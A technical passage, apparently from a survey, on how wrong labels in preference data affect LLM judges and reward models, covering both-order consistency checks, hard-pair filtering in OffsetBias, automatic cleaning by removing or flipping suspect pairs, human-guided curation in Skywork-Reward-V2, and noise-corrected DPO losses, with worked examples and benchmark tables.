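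A judge that always prefers the answer shown first matches the label in one order and contradicts it in the other, so the check removes the pair. Small models' verdicts often depend on the order in this way. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers made Llama3-8B's verdicts inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

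Removing these verdicts can also reduce label noise. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed. The judge follows position on 60% of pairs. On the other 40%, it gives the same verdict in both orders and is right 80% of the time. Filtering with a single order would leave 6.4% of labels wrong, because verdicts that follow position agree with right and wrong labels equally often. Using both orders removes those verdicts and lowers the noise rate to 2.7%.

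Like J1's order-consistency reward, the check can't remove a mistake that the judge makes in both orders. Such mistakes are a serious risk here because the judge starts out as the model that produced the labels. If that model misreads a clock in most of its 16 answers, it will probably prefer the same misreading when it judges, whichever answer comes first.

### Which pairs enter late

The share of data kept rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. Even a judge that flipped a coin for each order would match the label both times on 25% of pairs, so the untrained model must often have chosen an answer by its position. If its verdicts depended on order as often as Llama3-8B's, about 24% of pairs would have had consistent verdicts, and if four fifths of those matched the label, 19% would have been kept.

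*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position matters most when two answers are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that closeness also explains much of the disagreement between judges and people. The early rounds therefore probably kept mostly clear pairs, and the later rounds added closer pairs, where wrong labels are likely to be more common.

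An average noise rate would partly hide this. If 3% of the kept pairs were mislabeled when 190 of every 1,000 were kept, and 5% when 430 were kept later, then nearly 7% of the 240 extra pairs would be mislabeled. As with the Self-Taught Evaluator, the share kept would also rise if the judge had learned to justify wrong labels.

Some evidence suggests that the judge did learn. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, Lin and colleagues preferred the judge's later reasoning in 55% and its earlier reasoning in 10%. In one example, the judge compared two descriptions of a red bus, one of which called the bus blue. The first-round judge treated both as accurate and chose the correct one because it was more detailed, while the third-round judge identified the color error.

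### Overall results

Two benchmarks measured the judge's progress. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has 1,250 pairs, and *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either.

| Test | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, average | 0.383 | 0.452 | 0.521 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
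| – general requests | 0.297 | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.425 | 0.503 |
| – invented details | 0.304 | 0.362 | 0.529 | 0.426 | 0.514 |
| – reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.580 | 0.612 | 0.596 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| – short questions about images | 0.565 | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.689 |
| – safety | 0.317 | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.329 |

The final VL-RewardBench average slightly exceeds the 0.536 that Lin and colleagues list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But four small models all misjudged the benchmark's general and invented-detail pairs, which helps explain why the untrained judge scored only 0.30 on them. The trained judge scored about 0.5 on those pairs, which is chance level. It no longer strongly favored the wrong answer, which is useful, but these scores don't show that it could pick the right one.

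The judge improved most on tests that resemble its training pairs. Some of the invented-detail pairs come from a dataset that inserts errors into accurate descriptions, and the short image questions pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Long captions are also close to the training data, but the judge's accuracy at telling correct from incorrect captions fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on one set of them. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of images in that set. Wrong labels on the training captions could also have contributed.

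The safety gain of 0.012 is about a dozen of 1,008 pairs. Half of these pairs show a person and ask something like whether the person is rich or poor, and the right answer is "unclear". Lin and colleagues note that they generated no biased or toxic answers to train on. Majority voting could even make the judge worse on these pairs, because a model that usually answers "rich" would label that answer as better than "unclear".

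The safety score may also reflect a preference for length. Li, Fan and colleagues trained scoring models of different sizes on the same kind of edited captions, and two of them scored 0.998 and 0.187 on the rich-or-poor type of question. They attribute the gap to one model favoring longer captions and the other favoring shorter ones.

### Majority labels against correct answers

For the main comparison, Lin and colleagues replaced the majority answer with the dataset's correct answer and paired it with an incorrect one. The judge trained on majority answers outperformed the one trained on correct answers by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's short image questions.

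Lin and colleagues don't say whether these leads are percentage points or relative gains. The majority judge averaged 0.596 on reasoning over the four rounds. A lead of 8.6 points would put the judge trained on correct answers at 0.51, below the untrained model, which conflicts with their statement that this training helped. Relative gains fit that statement better and would mean leads of about 5 and 6 points. On the 318 reasoning pairs, 5 points is about 15 pairs.

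The paper also reports no repeated training runs. The score on invented details fell by ten points between the second and third rounds and then recovered most of the loss, so differences of 5 or 6 points between single runs could partly be chance.

The paper's first explanation is that majority labels left more training data because the judge agreed with them more often. Cutting the majority set to the size of the correct-answer set reduced its lead but didn't eliminate it, so more data seems to explain part of the lead.

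When the majority answer is correct, both methods mark the same answer as better. The extra data must therefore have come largely from questions where the majority differed from the dataset's answer, at least in the first round, when both methods used the same judge. Many of the resulting labels were presumably wrong, and the judge accepted them because it made the same mistake. Others may have been right, with the majority answer only worded differently, such as "automobile" where the dataset has "car". If so, the supposedly correct labels were noisier than they looked, and the comparison was biased against them.

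Another explanation is that majority labels match the distinctions the model can make. If only 2 of 16 samples reach the correct answer, the model has little basis for preferring it. The judge may still choose it in both orders by chance or for an irrelevant reason, which training then reinforces. A majority label on the same question would be wrong, but the judge's argument for it would reflect what the model can detect in the image. This could explain why majority labels kept a lead when the training sets were equal in size, but nobody has tested it separately.

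Lin and colleagues also suggest that a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In their example, one answer copies a long number from an image with an extra zero. The judge correctly prefers the other answer, but only because it describes the font and layout. Both methods have this weakness because neither checks the judge's reasoning. Majority voting only compares the model's answers to the original question. Bad reasoning can explain the lead only if it is more common with correct-answer labels, perhaps because of the lucky verdicts just described.

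A correct final answer can also come from flawed reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts read worked solutions with correct final answers, and had to discard 40% of the samples for this reason. An answer that the model reaches repeatedly may be less likely to be a lucky guess than one it reaches once or twice, so majority labels could have an advantage when the answers include reasoning.

Majority labels don't always help. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a vision-language model on its own majority answers to 250 chart questions, and its accuracy on other kinds of chart fell in all five runs. Lin and colleagues' recipe may guard against this by using the original model's answers in every round, so the labels don't drift as the judge changes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that fixing majority labels in advance kept training stable, while taking them from the changing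 model could make training collapse.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared majority and correct-answer rewards for a text model learning mathematics. Wrong majorities did little harm to any single update, because their errors pointed in different directions on different problems and largely canceled out. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random also left the average direction intact, but flipping the same share according to answer length nearly destroyed it. By the end of training, though, correct-answer rewards had raised majority-vote accuracy on a standard test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority rewards had raised it only to 77.2%. This ranking is the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found, perhaps because no judge filtered the training data here by whether it agreed with the labels.

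## OffsetBias: when keeping only hard pairs raises the share of wrong labels

The vision-language judge learned only from pairs whose labels it already agreed with. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) instead discarded pairs when two judges both agreed with the label, to keep hard examples that would teach a judge not to prefer polished but wrong answers. But a good judge tends to disagree with a wrong label, so this filter keeps most of the mislabeled pairs while discarding many correctly labeled ones.

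### How the pairs are made and checked

Park and colleagues first collected cases where judges had chosen the wrong answer. The judges tended to favor answers that were long, cited specific studies or figures, or summarised a text that the user had forgotten to include. GPT-4 did poorly when the researchers asked it to write wrong answers with one of these features. It did better when they specified only the kind of error and left the style open.

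In 3,062 of the final 8,504 pairs, GPT-4 altered an instruction and answered the new version. That answer was marked worse than one from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. In one pair, the user asks for ten ways to conserve energy, and GPT-4's much longer answer lists ten ways to save water.

In the other 5,442 pairs, the better answer came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote the worse one with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. One flawed answer gives detailed advice on creating an online store but begins by saying that you need a physical one.

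GPT-4 then checked the labels. For altered instructions, it judged whether the two instructions meant the same thing. For planned flaws, it judged from the instruction and the flawed answer whether the answer was correct. Park and colleagues dropped the pair if GPT-4's verdict was yes.

Neither check covers the answer marked better. In the earlier example about German rivers, the two requests differ, so the pair could pass the first check even though the answer marked better includes the Seine. The second check can confirm that the answer marked worse has an error, but the answer marked better may have a more serious one.

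The difficulty filter came last. GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama-3-8B trained on existing preference data judged each pair, and Park and colleagues discarded the pairs that both models judged correctly. The filter and the label checks together removed about 60% of the candidates, so there must have been about 21,000 initially. Park and colleagues don't say how many pairs each step removed, and they describe no human audit of the training data.

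### What the judge gained

Park and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on existing preference data with and without the new pairs. The new pairs raised its average score on LLMBar's four adversarial groups from 63.7% to 76.3%. They also raised its score from 66.3% to 85.0% on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 test pairs that the researchers selected or wrote to cover the judges' biases. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 86.9% on EvalBiasBench.

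They also left out one kind of pair at a time. The first row below combines their published scores for the judge trained without OffsetBias. HHH tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench verdicts come from people and GPT-4.

| OffsetBias pairs added | LLMBar, all pairs | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Altered instructions only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
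| Planned flaws only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

Training pairs made by altering instructions helped mainly on LLMBar, which contains pairs made the same way. Pairs with planned flaws brought most of the gain on the other two tests but, used alone, none on LLMBar. LLMBar has 47 pairs with deliberately unhelpful answers, each judged in both orders. After training on both kinds of pair, the judge got only one more of those 94 verdicts right, although most of the new training pairs were similar to these. Wrong labels could be one reason, but the sample is small.

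Park and colleagues also made a reward model by training on these pairs and merging the result with an existing model. Its RewardBench score rose from 85.8 to 89.8, though its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 97.2. In later tests reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), it came second among nine older reward models on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, but last of eight at predicting human votes. Telling how much the new pairs contributed to either result would require the original model's scores on these tests.

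### How the filter concentrates wrong labels

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs still have reversed labels after the label checks. Suppose also that both judges agree with the label on 60% of the correct pairs and 10% of the reversed ones, and that neither agrees with it on 10% of the correct pairs and 60% of the reversed ones. On the remaining 30% of each group, only one judge agrees with the label.

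| Judges that agree with the label | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 570 | 5 | 0.9% |
| One | 285 | 15 | 5.0% |
| Neither | 95 | 30 | 24.0% |

The difficulty filter discards the first row and keeps 380 correct and 45 reversed pairs, so the noise rate rises from 5% to 10.6%. Keeping only the first row would lower the rate to 0.9%, but would discard all 380 correct pairs that at least one judge got wrong, which are the most useful for training.

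Keeping only the pairs that split the judges would remove the easy pairs and leave the noise rate at 5%. The rate stays at exactly 5% because of the particular numbers used here, but the general idea is sensible, because the pairs that both judges get wrong are the ones whose labels are most suspect.

Repeating the recipe with much stronger judges could leave a developer with fewer pairs and a larger share of wrong labels. If both judges agreed with the label on 90% of the correct pairs and 2% of the reversed ones, the filter would keep 95 correct and 49 reversed pairs, a noise rate of 34%.

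Removing 60% of the candidates for the published dataset could raise the share of reversed pairs by a factor of at most 2.5, even if every reversed pair survived all the checks. If 4% of the original candidates were reversed, for example, at most 10% of the final pairs would be reversed.

The filter also tends to keep ambiguous pairs. If two answers are equally good and each judge picks one at random, both judges will agree with the label a quarter of the time, so the filter keeps the other three quarters of such pairs. It will keep even more if the answer labeled worse is more polished, because the judges will tend to choose it.

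### Did wrong labels limit the gain?

Training on the dataset still improved the judge in every category of LLMBar, HHH and MT-Bench. Zeng and colleagues inspected LLMBar by hand, so the judge can't have improved there just by reproducing errors in the training labels. The new pairs must have contained more useful information than misleading information.

Park and colleagues also diluted the wrong labels by adding the 8,504 pairs to about 72,000 other comparisons. If 10% of the new pairs were reversed, the reversed pairs would make up about 1% of all the comparisons.

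But a judge can improve even when wrong labels limit its improvement, and some of the gain may not have required correct labels. Park and colleagues note that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in existing training sets but most of the rejected ones in OffsetBias. Even a pair with reversed labels can therefore weaken a judge's preference for GPT-4's style, though it also trains the judge to prefer the worse content. Park and colleagues warn that their dataset introduces the opposite bias and shouldn't be used alone.

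A blind audit of 400 random pairs from before the difficulty filter and 400 from after it would show how much the filter had raised the share of wrong labels. With reliable auditors, each sample would measure a 10% share to within about three percentage points.

To find out whether wrong labels limited the gain, someone would have to correct them and retrain the judge, as suggested for RankJudge, then see whether it did consistently better on hand-checked tests. Banerjee and colleagues estimated $1.30 per human label, so one reading of every pair would cost about $11,000, though careful fact-checking would cost more. Training another judge on the same number of pairs without the difficulty filter would show whether selecting hard pairs helped. Park and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

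### Keeping only pairs the model gets right

Developers have also used the opposite filter, keeping only pairs that a model already ranks correctly. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained on all the OffsetBias pairs but filtered WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. They first dropped its ordinary pairs because an early version of their reward model already did well on them. When they added all the adversarial pairs, the model lost more in general ability than it gained in safety. Adding only the adversarial pairs that the early model had ranked correctly improved safety with almost no loss of general ability. A model can still learn from such a pair if it ranked the answers correctly by only a small margin.

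This type of filter seems to help most when the labels are poor. *WorldPM* (2025) tested it on forum data by removing every pair that an existing reward model ranked against its label. Filtering improved the trained model on all benchmarks when the data came from Quora, but helped much less with data from StackExchange, which has stricter quality control.

Similarly, in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained only on pairs the paper calls "robust" produced a better chat model than one trained on the full dataset. The paper takes this as a sign of noise in the full dataset. But the excluded pairs may have been correctly labeled but too hard for the reward model, as Gao and colleagues argued about difficult pairs in general.

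In Gao and colleagues' experiments, dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback improved their chat models on general requests but lowered their scores on GSM8K's mathematical problems. One model scored 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary training and 28.6% when only the hardest 40% was dropped. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the removal of mathematical examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points.

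### Telling hard pairs from mislabeled ones

Gao and colleagues also examined nine pairs from a smaller dataset: the three easiest, three near the point where further training began to hurt, and the three hardest. The middle three had correct labels but required skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Two of the hardest three seemed mislabeled. In one, the user asks whether a sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets and gives three options. The answer marked worse is "Yes", and the one marked better excitedly explains how to get a passport. Nine pairs are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that wrong labels are concentrated at the very top of the difficulty scale, which is also where RankJudge makes its cut.

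Removing the hardest pairs still discards some with correct labels. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning, and not yet learned* (2021) describes a similar problem in image classification. Images with wrong labels keep a high loss under a model that hasn't trained on them, so that loss can be used to avoid them. The paper argues that using this loss alone is not enough.

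One solution is to compare two judges, the one in training and another trained only on checked labels. A pair is worth keeping if its loss is high under the first judge and low under the second. In this invented example, the percentages are the probabilities each judge gives to the label.

| Pair | Judge in training | Judge trained on checked labels | First loss minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |
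| Hard, correct label | 30% | 90% | 1.10 |
| Reversed label | 10% | 5% | −0.69 |

Ranking pairs by the difference between the two judges' losses puts the hard, correctly labeled pair first, whereas ranking by the first judge's loss alone would put the reversed pair first. Ranking by the difference fails if the second judge makes the same mistake that produced a wrong label, or if the pair is too hard for that judge as well.

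For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used a comparable rule to select about 5 million pairs. They trained a separate reward model only on human-checked labels. They kept a pair if this model agreed with its label and if either their main reward model or a group of language models also agreed. A pair could therefore qualify even if the main model got it wrong.

Methods that try to identify wrong labels directly can also flag many correct ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels. Two existing methods found nearly all the flips, but one also flagged 14–18% of the correctly labeled comparisons and the other 28–37%. Most of the comparisons they flagged had correct labels.

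Close pairs might also be used differently. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that chat models did worse when they learned to prefer one of two closely rated answers over the other, but improved when they learned to imitate the higher-rated one. That makes sense, because if both answers are good, it matters little which one the model copies. This doesn't help a judge, whose task is to tell the answers apart.

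Other developers have relied on people to label the hard pairs. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a judge of video clips with sound. In a pilot with 200 hard pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time, so annotators labeled all 9,146 hard pairs. Gemini then wrote the reasoning, and the developers kept only judgments that matched the human choice and scored the preferred clip higher on every quality the annotators had cited. This filter removed more than half of the hard pairs, leaving 4,436.

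Human labels also depend on how much help the annotators get. In a test by Liu and colleagues, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and language models to help them check the answers raised it by 3.2 points. The annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time, but reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by at most 0.6 points.

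## Automatic cleaning: removing, flipping and reweighting suspect pairs

Few developers can afford to have people check every pair. Rejection sampling and both-order checks filter pairs while a developer collects a judge's reasoning, but other methods detect suspect labels in any finished dataset. The developer can then remove the suspect pairs, flip their labels or change their weight in training. Without human labels to guide the search, removal has worked better than flipping, because the methods that find wrong labels also flag many correct ones.

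### Three ways to find suspect labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers. Three kinds of detector look for wrong labels directly:

- A judge's scores. GPT-4o scores both answers, and the label is suspect if the answer marked worse gets the higher score.
- Reward gaps. Eight reward models train on the dataset itself, each from a different random seed. The pairs with the smallest average reward margins, many of them negative, are suspect. The developer decides whether to flag 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data.
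- A vote. Six public reward models score the answers. The label is suspect if more than half of them prefer the answer marked worse or, in a stricter version, if all six do.

Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), so their results are about chat models, not judges. Another reward model then scored the models' answers. The table shows the average scores, where higher is better.

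| Detector and response | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge's scores, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge's scores, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gaps, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gaps, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
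| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score of all 13 methods on every dataset. It also raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms. With four other starting models, it helped in every test on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight tests on the other two datasets.

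Yeh and Li also tested removal and flipping with a detector based on how much the prompt helps a model predict each answer. With that detector included, flipping scored higher than removal in 4 of 20 comparisons, two of which used the unanimous vote. But it beat leaving the dataset alone in only three, once by 0.005 points.

Some of these scores are hard to explain by label noise. The majority vote flags every pair that the unanimous vote flags, and more. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs flagged unanimously roughly halved the score, while removing the larger set flagged by majority raised it by a third. Yeh and Li give one result per combination, so differences between training runs may partly explain this.

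Much of the gain may also come from better prompts. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by the majority vote, they found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or a request for product descriptions that included no product data. Flipping the label can't repair such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Another method ignored the labels and kept 6,000 prompts on varied topics and tasks, and it still did better than no cleaning on three of the four datasets.

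Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not count how many wrong labels each detector caught or how many correct ones it flagged.

### Why flipping needs a better detector

If a detector flags a correct label, removing the pair loses one good example, but flipping it creates a wrong label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are reversed, and the detector flags 80 of these along with 90 of the 900 correct pairs. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 20 wrong labels among 830, or 2.4%. Flipping them leaves the same 20 and adds 90 new ones, which raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 11%.

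This detector judges 89% of the pairs correctly, but fewer than half of the labels it flags are wrong, so flipping them fails. The same limit applied to Gao and colleagues' difficult pairs. If many flagged pairs are ambiguous, flipping replaces one baseless preference with another.

An older result seems to favor flipping. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and ranked its pairs by average reward margin. A new reward model trained only on pairs from the lowest 20% did worse than guessing, and flipping those pairs' labels before training gave a much better model. On a validation set, GPT-4's labels matched the originals on only 16.4% of the 500 lowest-ranked pairs, compared with 95.6% of the 500 highest. If GPT-4 was mostly right, more than half of the lowest-ranked labels were wrong, which is when flipping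 should help.

Yeh and Li found that flipping labels based on reward gaps did worse on HH-RLHF than removing the pairs. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because they compared flipped labels with the original labels on the same small subset. They didn't test whether a full dataset works better with those pairs flipped or removed.

### Mistakes the detector shares

A detector trained on a dataset can miss systematic errors in that dataset. In the earlier example of one-sentence requests, 9 of every 100 pairs wrongly favor the longer answer and 6 correctly favor the shorter one. A reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers for these prompts gives the 9 wrong labels positive margins and the 6 correct ones negative margins.

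Removing the pairs with negative margins would discard the 6 correct labels and raise the noise rate from 9% to 9.6%. Flipping them would raise it to 15%, and every pair in the group would then teach the wrong rule. Training eight reward models instead of one wouldn't help, because they would all learn from the same labels.

Public reward models weren't necessarily trained on these labels, so they have a better chance of catching such errors. But they may share other mistakes with each other. In a survey for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked open reward models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from that leaderboard.

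### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels as a guide

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million to train their reward models. In more than 99% of the pairs, models had written the prompt, the answers or both.

The work began with eight rounds of labeling by people and models. Annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. After each round, Liu and colleagues tested a reward model on the human labels and looked for unlabeled pairs similar to those it got wrong or judged with low confidence. A group of language models then labeled these pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. This stage covered about a million pairs. The resulting models sorted the remaining tens of millions without further human labels.

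Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost $0.10 to $0.70.

More data helped little without curation. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the first reward model. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset.

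Liu and colleagues also repeated the eight rounds without human labels, using only language models and the current reward model to find wrong labels. These are the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on each version.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Curated without people, suspect pairs removed | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Curated without people, suspect pairs flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
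| Curated with people, suspect pairs removed | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Curated with people, suspect pairs flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

With human guidance, flipping beat removal at every stage and ended four points ahead. Without it, flipping did worse than removal at seven of the nine stages, including the start. Flipping also keeps more pairs than removal, so some of its advantage with human guidance may come from the extra data. These tests used reward models, so they are more directly relevant to judges than Yeh and Li's tests.

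A check of the later, automatic stage helps explain the difference. People judged randomly chosen pairs that various filters had kept or flipped, and the table shows how often their judgments matched the resulting labels.

| Reward models used as the filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Two older models combined | 71% | 60% |
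| The project's main model | 78% | 79% |
| A model trained only on human-checked labels | 84% | 88% |
| The last two combined | 86% | 92% |

When the older 8-billion-parameter model flipped a label, people preferred the original 43% of the time. When the combined filter flipped one, they preferred the original only 8% of the time, so flipping recovered many useful pairs. Liu and colleagues trained an experimental model on the 26 million pairs plus flipped pairs from the 14 million they had discarded. It averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the same model trained without the flipped pairs.

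Even so, people disagreed with 14% of the labels that the best filter kept. Some of these disagreements may come from annotator error or differences of taste.

In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Filtering by language models raised the score by 0.9 points more when they were given similar human-labeled pairs as examples. With such examples, language models matched 93% of the human-checked labels on objective questions, compared with 75% without any human guidance. People working without language models matched 81%. However, the annotators who set the reference labels could consult language models, so the comparison probably favored the methods that used them.

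### AURA: asking people about the uncertain cases

People can find more of the wrong labels on a small budget if they check the ones most likely to be wrong. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how likely each of a judge's verdicts is to match a human's. The method starts with a few comparisons that people have checked and learns from a frozen reward model's internal representations of the answers. It applies what it learns to similar comparisons, sends some of the uncertain ones to people to check, and repeats. Finally, it reverses the verdicts it classes as probably wrong.

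GPT-5.4's verdicts matched human preferences on 63.9% of 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, a net gain of about 97 correct verdicts, or roughly one per label. Four standard methods that learned from 590 human labels all made the verdicts less accurate.

The gain was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker judge, whose agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels. Its original verdicts were little better than guesses, so there was much more to correct. The result was also less stable, varying by almost ten points between runs.

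With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method raised accuracy by 3.3 points, and it still raised accuracy by 2.8 points when people checked randomly picked comparisons instead of selected ones. The step that passes evidence between similar comparisons mattered far more than this selection. Without it, the method reversed over 2,000 verdicts instead of about 160, and accuracy fell from 63.6% to 53.4%.

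Zhang and colleagues used their method to correct judges' verdicts and did not train on the corrected verdicts. A developer could also use it to correct constructed labels, but it might miss an error that is common among similar pairs if nobody has checked any of them.

### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the noise rate can allow for it during training without deciding which labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a corrected loss for labels flipped at random with probability e:

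corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose e is 0.2 and the model scores the truly better answer 2 points above the other. As before, the ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13)/0.6, or about −0.54, for a right label and (0.8 × 2.13 − 0.2 × 0.13)/0.6, or about 2.79, for a wrong one. With 80% right labels and 20% wrong ones, the corrected loss averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss for a right label.

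The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the share of labels flipped. At 20% flips, the factor is 1.7. Because error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, this matches the earlier estimate that a developer needs 2.8 times as many labels.

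The correction also requires a good estimate of e. If the developer assumes 20% flips but the true rate is 30%, the average corrected loss equals the ordinary loss with 17% of labels wrong. If the true rate is only 10%, it overcorrects, and the model can keep lowering its average loss by making its margins larger. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning e by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data.

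At e = 0.2, the correction adds a constant push of one third towards each pair's label, however confident the model already is. Across many similar pairs, the pushes from right and wrong labels offset each other as intended. But a large model that can memorise individual pairs may fit each label separately, including the wrong ones.

In Yeh and Li's benchmark, where the true noise rate was unknown, the corrected loss gave lower scores than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. Removing pairs by majority vote raised its scores on all four. For reward models, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tests a related correction that also uses global error rates. After some UltraFeedback labels were flipped, the correction raised the share of variation in the original ratings that the model explained from 39.5% to only 40.9%.

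The correction also fails if errors are concentrated in one group. In the one-sentence example, the noise rate is 9% overall but 60% within the group. With e set to 0.09, the average loss for that group puts 62% of its weight on the wrong order, compared with 60% without correction.

### Estimating the error rate of each pair

Newer methods let the error rate vary between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, which predicts the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using the answers' lengths, how predictable they are to the chat model, and the chat model's reward margin. Training alternates between updating this predictor and updating the chat model. A pair has no effect if its predicted probability is 50%, and training reverses its label if the probability is higher.

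The study flipped labels according to features such as length, then measured how often the chat model's own probabilities ranked test pairs correctly. This is the closest its tests come to judging.

| Model trained on UltraFeedback | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss with one rate | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
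| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

FA-DPO did as well with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, but the test suited the method. The labels flipped were those of every pair that scored above a threshold on a formula of the same kind as FA-DPO's predictor, which could use only the length features in these tests. Errors in real constructed labels are unlikely to follow such a neat rule.

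*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties. It first trains the chat model with ordinary DPO for a while, then compares the model's margin on each pair with the recent average. A margin well above average supports the label, one well below supports reversing it, and one near the average suggests a tie, in which case training discourages any strong preference. Each pair gets a mixture of the three treatments.

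Cho and colleagues flipped labels at random and compared the resulting chat models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. These are the win rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Labels flipped | Corrected loss with one rate | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.4% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 35.0% | 71.3% |
| 30% | 26.9% | 61.9% |

The test had only 80 prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by about ten points either way. PLC-DPO's lead is much larger. Reversing labels also seems to have helped. In a separate test without added flips, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons on average, while a version that only reduced the weight of doubtful pairs won 53.4%. Cho and colleagues chose the four test sets where the differences between versions were clearest, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

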